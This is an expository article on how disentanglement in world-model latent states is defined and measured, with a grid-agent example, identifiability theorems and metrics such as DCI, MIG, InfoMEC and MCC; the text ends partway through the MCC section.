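# Disentanglement in Learned World Models: How It Is Measured and Whether Latent Geometry Makes It Easier to Read

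## Learned world models and the factors hidden in their states

A world model is a learned system that predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to an agent's actions. The agent may be a robot arm, a simulated walker or a program playing a video game. The term is used loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes uses ranging from predictive dynamics models to video generators and learned simulators. Latent dynamics models are a narrower family that make predictions about a short vector of numbers computed from the observations. This vector is called the latent state, and each number in it is a coordinate.

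The environment's factors are the quantities that vary in it, such as the agent's position, the direction it faces and how fast a joint is turning. Training usually gives the model no labels for these factors. It adjusts the latent state to improve the model's predictions, and a factor may end up in one coordinate, spread across many, or missing altogether. A state is disentangled if it keeps different factors in different coordinates, or in separate groups of coordinates, though the literature has more than one exact definition of the term.

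### Encoder, transition and planner

At each time step t the environment is in some state, the agent receives an observation such as a camera image, and it takes an action aₜ. The observation usually shows only part of the state. A single picture of a swinging pole gives its angle and not its speed, so the agent has to draw on its history hₜ, meaning the observations and actions so far. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, describes a latent world model as an encoder φ, which turns the history into a latent state, together with a transition, which predicts the next latent state from the present one and an action. In the simplest case, with no randomness:

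zₜ = φ(hₜ)

ẑₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, aₜ)

The hat marks a prediction. Feeding each prediction back into f produces a rollout, an imagined future several steps long.

A planner uses rollouts to choose actions. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical procedure for its system, LeWM. The planner encodes an image of the goal, draws 300 random action sequences, rolls each one out, and scores it by the squared distance between the last predicted state and the encoded goal. It keeps the 30 best sequences, draws new ones around them, and repeats. The agent carries out the resulting plan, takes a fresh observation and plans again, which is called model predictive control. Because the agent uses distances in latent space to choose its actions, the layout of that space affects control as well as how people read the state.

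For training, recorded observations and actions are enough. The model encodes two successive moments and predicts the later one from the earlier. The basic loss is the squared error, averaged over the data:

L = average of ‖ f(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁ ‖²

### Why prediction alone can empty the state

In ordinary regression the data fix the target, but here the target zₜ₊₁ comes from the same encoder that is being trained, so training can reduce the error by making the target easier to predict. Suppose the encoder maps every observation to one point c, and the transition leaves c unchanged. Every prediction is then exact and the loss is zero. *SJEPA* (2026) states formally that the constant encoder is a global minimum unless the representation is constrained in some way. Researchers call this failure representation collapse.

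*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared LeWM with and without its safeguard against collapse. Without the safeguard, prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, but planning success also fell on every task.

Collapse can also be partial. Suppose an agent on a five-by-five grid can turn left, turn right or step forward. Its next heading depends only on its present heading and the action, so an encoder that keeps the heading and discards the position also reaches zero loss. An encoder that keeps only the position cannot, because where a forward step leads depends on the heading.

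The usual remedies add a loss term that penalises a constant state. Reconstruction trains a decoder to reproduce the observation from the latent state, which it cannot do if all observations share one code. Contrastive training penalises the model unless its predicted state is closer to the true next state than to states from other transitions. *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* (Delliaux, François-Lavet and colleagues, 2025) uses a loss of this type. Reward prediction forces the state to keep whatever the reward depends on, but other information can still be lost. If the grid agent were rewarded only for facing north, for example, the state could omit its position. Prescribing a distribution requires the latent states, taken together, to match a chosen shape such as a Gaussian, which they cannot do if they are all identical.

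Some designers instead freeze an encoder pretrained on a large image collection and learn only the transition. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) proposes another solution, requiring the state to retain enough information to recover the agent's actions.

### Three systems, three training signals

DreamerV3 relies mainly on reconstruction (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*). A recurrent network carries a memory forward in time, and the model uses that memory and the encoded image to reconstruct its input and predict the reward. Further losses pull the predicted and encoded states together. These losses are switched off once the mismatch is below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so that making the states predictable does not strip them of information. A separate actor network learns to behave inside imagined rollouts and then acts without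 looking ahead. One configuration handled more than 150 tasks, including collecting diamonds in the game *Minecraft* from scratch. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap) reports that a successor, Dreamer 4, obtained the diamonds using only offline data.

TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) has no decoder. Training minimizes the sum of its errors in predicting the next latent state, the reward, and the value, which is the discounted total of future rewards. Its state therefore need not preserve the scene's appearance. At every step, the system plans in latent space and uses the learned value to estimate the rewards beyond the planning horizon. The same hyperparameters worked across 104 control tasks.

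LeWM is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a design Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. It learns to predict the representation of a future observation, rather than the image itself or a reward. Maes and colleagues add one term to the prediction loss, which projects the latent states onto 1,024 random directions and tests whether they follow a bell curve along each. This pushes the states towards a round Gaussian cloud in 192 dimensions. LeWM has 15 million parameters and plans up to 48 times faster than a model built on a large pretrained image encoder.

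These signals don't require each coordinate to represent a single factor. A sufficiently flexible decoder can undo any reversible scrambling of the state. An isotropic Gaussian is unchanged by rotation, so rotating all of LeWM's latent states and adjusting the transition to match leaves both terms of the loss unchanged, even if every new coordinate mixes several of the old ones.

### Two codes for one agent

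The grid agent's position is (x, y), where x and y count squares east and north of the central square, each from −2 to 2. Its heading is θ, measured anticlockwise from east. A separated code for this state is (x, y, cos θ, sin θ), with two coordinates for position and two for heading.

A mixed code describes the agent's position relative to the way it faces. Its first coordinate, a = x cos θ + y sin θ, is the agent's distance from the centre in the direction it is facing. Its second, b = −x sin θ + y cos θ, is the distance towards its left. The heading coordinates stay as they were. Here are both codes for an agent turning on the spot, two squares east and one square north of the centre:

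| Facing | Separated code (x, y, cos θ, sin θ) | Mixed code (a, b, cos θ, sin θ) |
|---|---|---|
| East | (2, 1, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 1, 0) |
| North | (2, 1, 0, 1) | (1, −2, 0, 1) |
| West | (2, 1, −1, 0) | (−2, −1, −1, 0) |
| South | (2, 1, 0, −1) | (−1, 2, 0, −1) |

Anyone who has one code can compute the other, so the two hold exactly the same information. A plot of the separated code over time shows at once that the agent is turning without moving, while in the mixed code all four numbers change.

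Suppose a monitor must raise an alarm whenever the agent enters the easternmost column. With the separated code, it only has to check whether x > 1. With the mixed code, no threshold on a weighted sum of the coordinates works. The four rows of the table add up to zero, as do the four rows for every other square on the grid, so any weighted sum averages zero over the four headings whether or not the agent is in that column. The monitor therefore needs a different rule for each heading.

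For control, each code has advantages. Away from the walls, a forward step in the mixed code adds one to a and changes nothing else, whichever way the agent faces, whereas in the separated code the effect of the step depends on the heading. The separated code is better suited to a planner that scores plans by latent distance, as LeWM's does. Turning round on the square in the table covers a squared distance of 4 in the separated code and 24 in the mixed one, though the agent stays on the same square. If the goal is a square with no heading specified, the separated code also lets the designer ignore the last two coordinates.

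Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested how much coordinates matter in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*. They took a simulated cart that must swing a pole upright and passed its true state through zero to three layers of a reversible nonlinear function before giving it to LeWM. The function preserves all the information in the state, but the system solved the task only with zero layers or one. In a separate test, they used the true simulator with added noise for the dynamics. The reward then tracked the accuracy of the rollouts, even where mixing the coordinates had made a linear readout poor. So mixing made the dynamics harder to learn, but the cart could still be controlled from mixed coordinates when the dynamics were good. Both results come from one small, deterministic task.

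### Present, apart, simple

Claims about latent states often mix three questions: whether a factor is present in the state, whether it is separate from the other factors, and whether the whole description is simple.

The standard test of presence is a probe, a small model that researchers train afterwards, on labelled data, to read a factor from latent states while the world model itself stays frozen. A common score is R², the share of the factor's variance that the readout explains:

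R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the factor's mean)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the mean scores 0. The score depends on the direction of prediction, and here the probe predicts the factor from the latent state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider score their probes by average error and also train a control on shuffled labels to show how large the error would be if the states carried no information about the factor.

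The answer depends on the kind of probe. If the grid agent visits all squares and headings equally often, a linear probe for x scores 1 on the separated code and exactly 0 on the mixed one. A probe that can multiply scores 1 on both, since x = a cos θ − b sin θ. Maes and colleagues therefore train linear probes to test whether a quantity is "linearly accessible" and small neural networks to test whether it is present but possibly entangled. On a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block, the linear probe of LeWM's states reached a correlation of 0.902 with the block's true angle, and the neural network reached 0.990. The angle is present, but its encoding is slightly nonlinear. On a robot-arm task, the correlations for the rotation of the arm's tip were only 0.124 and 0.213, so most of that information seems to be missing.

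A perfect linear probe score does not establish that a factor is encoded separately from the others. In the code (x + cos θ, x − cos θ, y, sin θ), half the sum of the first two coordinates is x, so the linear probe scores 1. But both of those coordinates change when the agent turns as well as when it steps east. Establishing separation requires examining what each coordinate encodes, and a probe that can combine all the coordinates does not show this.

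The simplicity of a description as a whole depends on how many coordinates it uses, what shape the states form, and how complicated the rules of motion are. Simplicity and separation can each occur without the other. Numbering the five columns of the grid in random order keeps position and heading in separate coordinates, but predicting a step then requires a lookup table. The mixed code blends position with heading but still has a very short rule for stepping forward. The collapsed state, which holds no information, is the simplest description of all.

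A manifold is a shape that resembles flat space up close, though as a whole it may curve or close up on itself. An agent's possible positions on an open floor form a patch of a plane, and its possible headings form a circle if it can turn to any angle. A single ordinary number represents heading poorly, because 359° and 1° are far apart as numbers but nearly the same direction. The pair (cos θ, sin θ), where θ is the heading, avoids this problem, as does a coordinate that wraps around.

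A group is a set of transformations in which combining any two gives another member, doing nothing is a member, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. Bracketing a chain of transformations differently does not change the result. Quarter turns form a group with four members, since four left turns equal no turn. Steps east and west on a walled grid do not form a group. An agent that pushes against the eastern wall stays put, so a step west then moves it to a new cell instead of undoing the push. If the grid wraps around, so that an agent leaving on the east side re-enters on the west, every step has an inverse and the steps form a group.

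Delliaux and colleagues built the wrap-around structure of simple environments into a latent space. In their smallest test, the agent moves around a ring of seven cells. They gave the model one circular latent coordinate and let it learn how far each action moves the state. The model learned a step of 2π/7, a seventh of a full turn. For a grid that wraps in both directions, they used one circle for the rows and one for the columns, which together make a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A constraint like this on the shape, distances, distribution or motion of latent states is a geometric prior. Here the designers had to know beforehand that the world wraps around, and the model learned only the step size.

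## Three definitions of a disentangled representation

The code (x, y, cos θ, sin θ) uses two coordinates for the heading, so whether it counts as disentangled depends on the definition. Researchers use three kinds of definition. The first concerns the individual coordinates, the second concerns how the latent state moves when something in the world moves, and the third concerns how far the training data determine the factors.

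### One factor per coordinate

Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, give three properties of an ideal code. In a modular code, each coordinate carries information about at most one factor. In a compact code, only one or a few coordinates carry information about each factor. In an explicit code, a simple mapping, such as a linear one, recovers the value of each factor. They note that another group had independently arrived at almost the same list.

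Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, make the first property precise. Suppose the environment turns factors s₁, …, sₙ into an observation, and the encoder turns the observation into a code with n parts. Together the two steps give a function m from factors to code, and the code is modular if each part depends on its own factor alone:

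zᵢ = mᵢ(sᵢ)

One can check this by holding sᵢ fixed, varying all the other factors, and seeing whether zᵢ changes. When the agent turns, x and y stay the same in the separated code, but a and b change in the mixed code because they give the agent's position relative to the direction it faces.

Modularity alone is too weak, since a constant code is perfectly modular. Zhang and Sugiyama therefore add a version of explicitness, which requires only that some decoder, however complex, can recover all the factors exactly. Explicitness alone is also too weak, because a code can satisfy it even after a rotation has mixed every factor into every coordinate, since a decoder can undo the rotation. They prove that if a code has both properties, a decoder can read each factor from its own part, so a monitor that uses only the heading can ignore the rest. But a code can allow this without being modular.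 If both parts of a code contain a full copy of position and heading, a decoder can read the position from one part and the heading from the other.

Compactness is disputed. Ridgeway and Mozer would drop it because it favours storing an angle as a single number, which jumps from 360° back to 0°, over storing it as the pair (sin θ, cos θ). They also argue that forcing a network to find a minimal code can leave training stuck in poor solutions. If compactness is optional, the separated code counts as disentangled.

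All of this assumes a list of factors. A code that stores x + y and x − y fails if the list contains x and y as separate factors, but it passes if the list contains position as a single two-dimensional factor with its own part of the code. The definition gives no reason to prefer either list.

### Separate parts for separate symmetries

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) replaces the list of factors with symmetries, meaning transformations that change some aspects of the world and leave others alone. On the grid that wraps around, one group of transformations, Gₓ, shifts the agent east or west without turning it. A second, G_y, shifts it north or south, and a third, G_θ, turns it on the spot. Any combination of shifts and turns is equivalent to applying one transformation from each group, in any order, so the full group of transformations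 is the direct product G = Gₓ × G_y × G_θ.

A group acts on a set of states if each of its members moves every state to some state, the do-nothing member moves none, and carrying out two members in succession has the same effect as their combination. Let W be the set of world states, Z the latent space, and f the function that takes a world state to its latent state by way of an observation. For Higgins and colleagues, f is disentangled with respect to G = G₁ × … × Gₙ if three conditions hold:

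1. G acts on Z as well as on W.
2. f(g·w) = g·f(w) for every transformation g and world state w. This is equivariance: transforming the world and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then applying the matching latent change.
3. Z splits into parts Z₁, …, Zₙ such that (g₁, …, gₙ)·(z₁, …, zₙ) = (g₁·z₁, …, gₙ·zₙ). Each subgroup moves its own part and leaves the others fixed.

The separated code meets all three. A shift east adds one to x (or takes it from 2 back to −2), and a turn changes only the pair (cos θ, sin θ). The pair forms a single part, and a part may have any number of dimensions, so the heading's two coordinates are allowed here. The mixed code fails because east–west and north–south movement cannot have separate parts. When the agent faces east, shifts east change a and shifts north change b, but when it faces north, shifts east change b and shifts north change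 a.

A stricter, linear version requires every transformation to act on the latent state as a matrix. As *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) formulates it, each subgroup Gₖ has its own matrices ρₖ(gₖ) acting on its own subspace Zₖ, so the matrix for the whole transformation has these as blocks along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A turn by an angle α does this to the heading:

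(cos θ, sin θ) → (cos α cos θ − sin α sin θ, sin α cos θ + cos α sin θ)

That is multiplication by a rotation matrix, so the heading already satisfies the linear version. The coordinate x does not, because multiplying by a matrix can't add one to x and wrap around at the edge. Higgins and colleagues solve this by mapping x and y onto circles too. On a five-column grid, x becomes (cos 2πx/5, sin 2πx/5), and y is encoded the same way, which makes six coordinates including the heading.

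*Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat, 2019) shows that the linear version needs four coordinates to represent position on a wrap-around grid, although two are enough without linearity. If a single coordinate represented the agent's column on the five-column grid, linearity would require each step east to multiply it by a constant c. Five steps east bring the agent back to where it started, so c⁵ = 1. The only real solution is c = 1, which means the coordinate would never change as the agent moved.

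Higgins and colleagues expect linearity to make a transition model easier to learn. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues tested a related task, predicting which action took the agent from one state to the next. The linear representation did best when they limited the classifier's size, and the nonlinear one did best when they limited the amount of data. The advantage was small, and with enough data and capacity every representation reached 100% accuracy, including one that was not disentangled.

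They also prove that a constant code satisfies even the linear definition for every group, since a latent state that never changes is trivially equivariant. So this definition, like modularity, needs a separate guarantee that the state retains information.

Whether a code counts as disentangled also depends on how one splits the group into subgroups. Higgins and colleagues point out that a code with one part for position and one for colour is disentangled if all shifts form a single subgroup, but entangled if horizontal and vertical shifts count separately. A split can even mix the factors people care about. For example, let x be the column on a grid whose four columns wrap around, and let k be the heading in quarter turns, from 0 to 3. "Shift east" and "shift east while turning left" generate two subgroups whose direct product contains every east–west shift and every turn. Relative to this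 split, the code (x − k, k), with subtraction that wraps at four, is disentangled, though its first coordinate blends position with heading. Higgins and colleagues would call such a split unnatural. They assume that the structure of the world determines a natural one, and leave finding it to future work.

Some groups cannot be split into a direct product. Rotating an object in three dimensions by 90° about one axis and then about another gives a different result if the order is reversed, so the group of these rotations is not a direct product of rotations about three axes. Roll, pitch and yaw therefore cannot have separate parts of the representation under this definition, even though they seem like natural factors. The same problem arises if the symmetries are the grid agent's own actions. An agent facing east that steps forward and then turns left ends up one square east, but if it turns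 first it ends up one square north. Its position and heading can be separated only if the symmetries include shifts in compass directions instead of forward steps, and the agent needs different actions at different headings to make the same shift.

Other environments have no suitable group. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues mention those where an agent can eat an item, an action it cannot undo, and those where an obstacle breaks the symmetry of movement for an agent close to it.

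### Recovery up to a known ambiguity

Identifiability concerns what the data can determine before any model is trained, whereas modularity and the symmetry conditions apply to a finished code. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a statistical model identifiable if two different settings of its parameters always produce different distributions of observations. In their example of a model that is not identifiable, a computer simulates a coin toss by drawing a number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on μ/σ, so no number of tosses can determine μ or σ.

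With latent factors some ambiguity always remains, since the data do not fix the order in which a model lists them. A theorem therefore has to state how much ambiguity it allows. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, say that an encoder identifies the factors s up to a class of transformations if its output is h(s) for some h in that class. An identifiability theorem guarantees this for every solution that fits the training criterion perfectly, whereas a single training run might produce a tidy code by luck. The smaller the class, the stronger the guarantee:

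| Recovery up to | Learned state | What a model could return for a true position (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible map | z = h(s) | (x, y + x²) |
| An invertible linear map | z = As | (x + y, x − y) |
| Order, and an invertible function of each factor | zᵢ = hᵢ(s_π(i)) | (eʸ, x) |
| Order and scale | zᵢ = cᵢ s_π(i) | (2y, −x) |
| Order and sign | zᵢ = ± s_π(i) | (y, −x) |

Here A is an invertible matrix, π reorders the factors, and each cᵢ is a nonzero constant. The rows are ordered by strength, except that neither the linear guarantee nor the one in the third row implies the other. A linear map can mix factors but can't transform them nonlinearly, while the functions in the third row can transform each factor nonlinearly but can't mix it with others. The last three rows are all forms of component-wise identifiability, because each coordinate depends on a single factor.

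The difference between a linear guarantee and a component-wise one matters most when a system has to act through a single coordinate. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must slide a cup to the left without moving the knife beside it. If one coordinate mixes the positions of both objects, a change meant for the cup also shifts the knife. The strongest theorem the paper cites for LeJEPA, a joint-embedding model trained towards a Gaussian latent distribution, gives only the linear guarantee. Reading the positions is less of a problem, since a linear probe can recover them equally well from a linearly mixed code or a component-wise one.

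### Codes on which the definitions disagree

The agent's heading θ does not fit neatly into the ladder, because the basic version requires as many coordinates as factors, and the separated code has four coordinates for the agent's three factors. If cos θ and sin θ count as two factors, the code matches the true factors exactly, but these two are not independent, because each determines the other up to sign. The table below uses this convention to compare four codes for the wrap-around grid. Its symmetry column uses the split into east–west shifts, north–south shifts and turns.

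| Code | Modular? | Symmetry-based? | Equal to (x, y, cos θ, sin θ) up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated code | Yes | Yes | Nothing; it is exact |
| Separated code, with all four axes rotated together | No | Yes | A linear map |
| Mixed code (a, b, cos θ, sin θ) | No | No | An invertible nonlinear map |
| Constant code | Yes, but it carries no factor | Yes, trivially | No invertible map |

The second row poses the most difficulty for anyone who wants to read a latent vector one number at a time. Higgins and colleagues stress that the parts of the latent space need not align with its coordinate axes. A rotation can therefore spread position and heading across all four numbers, and the code still satisfies the symmetry-based definition because each part still has its own subspace. Someone has to find those subspaces before the code is readable. The definitions disagree in the opposite way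 about a code that stores roll, pitch and yaw in three coordinates, which is modular but fails the symmetry-based definition.

### Why pictures alone cannot settle the matter

Suppose a model trains on single images, each drawn independently, with no record of their order or of any action. Let s₁ and s₂ be an object's distances east and north of some point, and suppose they are independent, each following a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

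p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)

Now rotate the axes by an angle α to get two new quantities:

u₁ = s₁ cos α − s₂ sin α

u₂ = s₁ sin α + s₂ cos α

A rotation preserves distance from the origin, so u₁² + u₂² = s₁² + s₂². It also preserves areas. Therefore (u₁, u₂) has the same density as (s₁, s₂), and u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard Gaussians.

If a function g turns s into an image, another function can produce the same image from u by rotating u back into s and then applying g. The two accounts of the data give every image the same probability, so more images would not help to decide between them. Yet at α = 45°, an object that moves due east changes both u₁ and u₂. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the problem to classical factor analysis, where statisticians have known it for decades as the indeterminacy of factor rotation.

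An isotropic Gaussian is unusual because rotating it leaves its distribution unchanged. If s₁ and s₂ were instead uniform, their joint distribution would fill a square. A 45° rotation would turn the square into a diamond, in which an extreme value of u₁ forces u₂ to be near zero, so u₁ and u₂ would not be independent. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this loss of independence to recover the factors, up to order and scale, when the observations are an invertible linear function of independent, non-Gaussian factors.

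Images are not a linear function of position, so the ambiguity returns. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that infinitely many solutions always exist if the function that mixes the factors is unrestricted. The underlying construction, which Hyvärinen and colleagues credit to Darmois in 1952, takes any two continuous variables v₁ and v₂. It keeps v₁ and replaces v₂ with its rank r, the probability of a smaller v₂ among cases that share the same v₁. For every value of v₁, r is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so r is independent of v₁. Because v₁ was arbitrary, it could be any blend of the true factors, and any such blend can therefore pass for an independent component.

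Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a theorem about disentanglement in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. If s is a vector of two or more independent factors whose joint distribution has a density, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(s) has the same distribution as s, but each coordinate of f(s) depends on every factor almost everywhere (∂fᵢ/∂sⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j). A code that is disentangled with respect to s is therefore entangled with respect to f(s), and the images are compatible with either set of factors.

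The theorem also applies to uniform factors. If two independent factors are uniform between 0 and 1, we can convert each to the Gaussian value with the same rank, rotate the pair by 45°, and convert back to ranks. This gives two new independent uniform variables. The point (0.50, 0.50) stays where it is, but (0.84, 0.50) becomes roughly (1, 0) on the Gaussian scale, then (0.71, 0.71) after the rotation, and finally (0.76, 0.76). Changing only the first factor from 0.50 to 0.84 therefore moves both new coordinates from 0.50 to about 0.76.

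*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the result holds even with infinite data. The result covers all possible ways of generating images, but real ones may have structure that a well-chosen model favours, so some attempts could still succeed. Researchers call such preferences inductive biases, and Locatello and colleagues argue for stating them openly. Their experiments suggest that the usual ones were not reliable. They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets, and found that the random seed and the tuning settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no way to identify the good models without labels.

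### What time and actions add

A world model trains on sequences, which narrows the possible sets of factors. If two factors are independent processes, the present value of one must be independent of both the present and past values of the other. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that each time lag therefore adds constraints that a false set of factors may violate.

The Gaussian example shows when this works. Let each factor keep a share ρᵢ of its previous value at every step and receive fresh Gaussian noise that holds its variance at 1:

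sᵢ(t + 1) = ρᵢ sᵢ(t) + noise

After a 45° rotation, the covariance between u₁ at one step and u₂ at the step before is (ρ₁ − ρ₂)/2. If ρ₁ = 0.9 and ρ₂ = 0.5, the covariance is 0.2, which shows that u₁ and u₂ are mixtures. If the two factors drift at the same rate, as east–west and north–south position easily could, the covariance is zero and the rotation can't be detected, just as it couldn't be in still images.

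Factors can also be identified if they change over time in a non-Gaussian way. Hyvärinen and colleagues report a 2017 proof that covers nonlinear mixing. If independent factors depend on their own past strongly enough and in a sufficiently non-Gaussian way, the data determine each of them up to order and a function that always rises or always falls. In *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020) assume that factors mostly change a little and occasionally jump, which leaves only their order and signs undetermined.

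Caselles-Dupré and colleagues argue that a learner cannot satisfy the symmetry-based definition without actions. Their example is an object whose colour cycles through red, green, blue in one world and red, blue, green in another. Both worlds contain the same states and have the same abstract group of symmetries, so they can produce identical collections of still images. But "next colour" takes red to green in one and to blue in the other, so a latent action that matches the first world is wrong for the second. The same ambiguity arises in a wrap-around grid, whose five columns could follow one another in 24 different cyclic orders. To tell such worlds apart, a learner needs transitions, each consisting of an observation, the action taken, and the observation that followed.

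The argument applies to the encoder and the latent action together, but is weaker for the encoder alone. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained an encoder on still images of a disc on a wrap-around plane, and it learned the disc's x and y coordinates, up to scale, because its inductive biases happened to suit the data. The images did not show how each movement should change the code, so the researchers trained a second network on transitions to learn this.

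Transitions alone are not enough either. In another experiment, the same team gave the model four latent coordinates and had it learn a matrix for each action. In one version, they fixed in advance which entries could differ from those of an identity matrix, so that horizontal moves affected one pair of coordinates and vertical moves affected the other. The model then separated x from y. When they did not restrict the matrices, the model still learned linear actions that described the movements, but it mixed x and y. Delliaux and colleagues also specify in advance which coordinates an action may change.

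A code can predict perfectly and still mix horizontal and vertical position. Suppose that, on the five-by-five grid, one pair of coordinates records the angle 2π(x + y)/5 on a circle and another pair records the angle 2π(x − y)/5. A step east turns both pairs by 72°, while a step north turns the first pair forwards by 72° and the second back by the same angle. Prediction is perfect because every action is an exact rotation and the two pairs together determine the agent's square. The code is disentangled with respect to diagonal shifts, since each of these turns only one pair. It fails only if one has already chosen the compass directions as the ones to separate.

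## Scores that compare latent coordinates with known factors

The definitions in the last section are all-or-nothing, but trained encoders usually satisfy them only in part. Researchers therefore use scores, which require a set of N moments with known latent states and true factors. A simulator can supply the true factors. Below, s₁, …, s_d are the factors and z₁, …, z_m are the latent coordinates.

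The choice of score matters a great deal. Klindt and colleagues evaluated one of their models on pictures of simple shapes, using seven scores that each run from 0 to 100. Averaged over ten training runs, the model got 100 on one score and 8.1 on another. The first score used a classifier to identify which factor the researchers had held fixed. The second measured the gap between how well the best and second-best coordinates predicted each factor.

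### DCI: how much a probe relies on each coordinate

DCI, which Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams proposed in 2018, consists of three separate scores: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. These correspond to modularity, compactness and explicitness, respectively.

To compute DCI, one trains a probe to predict each factor from all the coordinates, then measures how much each coordinate contributes to its predictions. The probe may be a lasso (linear regression with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero) or a random forest (an average of many decision trees). For a lasso, the importance Wⱼᵢ of coordinate j for factor i is the size of the coordinate's weight. For a forest, it is how much the splits on that coordinate improve the trees.

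Dividing each row of W by its total gives the share of coordinate j's importance that goes to each factor. The modularity of the coordinate is one minus the entropy of these shares:

pⱼᵢ = Wⱼᵢ / Σₖ Wⱼₖ

Dⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ pⱼᵢ log_d pⱼᵢ

The overall score D is the average of the Dⱼ, weighted by each coordinate's total importance. Compactness is computed the same way from the columns of W, with qⱼᵢ = Wⱼᵢ / Σₖ Wₖᵢ and Cᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ qⱼᵢ log_m qⱼᵢ. The overall compactness score is the average of the Cᵢ over the factors. Informativeness is one minus the probe's normalised error. All three scores range from 0 to 1.

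Here is a small example with two factors and three coordinates:

| Coordinate | Importance for x | Importance for y | Dⱼ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| z₂ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| z₃ | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 |

The first coordinate's importance is split 90/10. The entropy of that split is 0.47 bits, so the coordinate scores 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. The second coordinate is split 50/50 and scores 0. The overall modularity is 0.5 × 0.53 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.67. The second coordinate hardly lowers it because neither probe uses that coordinate much. For compactness, the columns score 0.70 and 0.42, which average to 0.56.

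These values depend on the number of factors because the logarithm has base d. If the list contained eight factors, a coordinate split 50/50 between two of them would score 0.67 instead of 0, and one split 90/10 would score 0.84. DCI scores from environments with different numbers of factors are therefore not comparable.

### Scores based on mutual information

The mutual information I(s; z) is the amount by which knowing z reduces uncertainty about s. It is zero if s and z are independent. If s is discrete and z determines s exactly, the mutual information equals the entropy H(s), the total uncertainty about s. Unlike correlation, mutual information detects relationships of any shape.

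The mutual information gap (MIG) compares the two coordinates that are most informative about each factor, z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎:

MIG = average over i of [I(sᵢ; z₍₁₎) − I(sᵢ; z₍₂₎)] / H(sᵢ)

The mutual information gap ranges from 0 to 1 and tests compactness but not modularity, since one coordinate can be the most informative for two factors. A heading stored as (cos θ, sin θ) gets a gap of about zero because the two coordinates are equally informative. Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024), in *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, argue that the gap is too harsh on a factor that occupies just two coordinates. They propose subtracting the root mean square of all the other entries from the largest one, so that the score also depends on the entries below the top two.

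InfoMEC, which Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, introduced, has separate scores for modularity (InfoM), explicitness (InfoE) and compactness (InfoC). It starts from a table of normalised values, NMIᵢⱼ = I(sᵢ; zⱼ) / H(sᵢ), after removing coordinates that barely vary. InfoM takes the largest entry for each coordinate as a share of that coordinate's total, averages these shares, and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1:

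InfoM = [average over j of (maxᵢ NMIᵢⱼ / Σᵢ NMIᵢⱼ) − 1/d] / (1 − 1/d)

InfoC applies the same calculation to each factor across the coordinates, with 1/m in place of 1/d. InfoE measures how much a linear model that uses all the coordinates reduces uncertainty about each factor. For a continuous factor, this equals the R² of a linear regression from the latent coordinates to the factor.

Suppose the normalised mutual information equalled the importances in the table above. The coordinates' largest shares would be 0.9, 0.5 and 1, which average 0.8, so InfoM would be 0.6. The 90/10 coordinate alone would score 0.8, compared with 0.53 under DCI, and the weak coordinate z₂ would count as much as the others. The two scores can therefore differ in level even when computed from the same numbers. In Hsu and colleagues' experiments, a plain autoencoder averaged 0.40 on InfoM and 0.12 on DCI's modularity.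 The two sets of metrics were closer in how they ranked models, with rank correlations of 0.80 for modularity, 0.77 for explicitness and 0.59 for compactness.

They rank compactness as least important. A state with more active coordinates than factors can't be both perfectly modular and perfectly compact, because at least two coordinates must encode the same factor.

Mutual information is hard to estimate for continuous variables. Most earlier implementations sort the values into bins, and the result depends on the bin size. Hsu and colleagues instead use an estimator based on the distances between neighbouring data points.

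### MCC: matching coordinates to factors

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with a different coordinate and averages the absolute correlations, using whichever pairing π gives the highest total:

MCC = max over π of (1/d) Σᵢ |Corr(sᵢ, z_π(i))|

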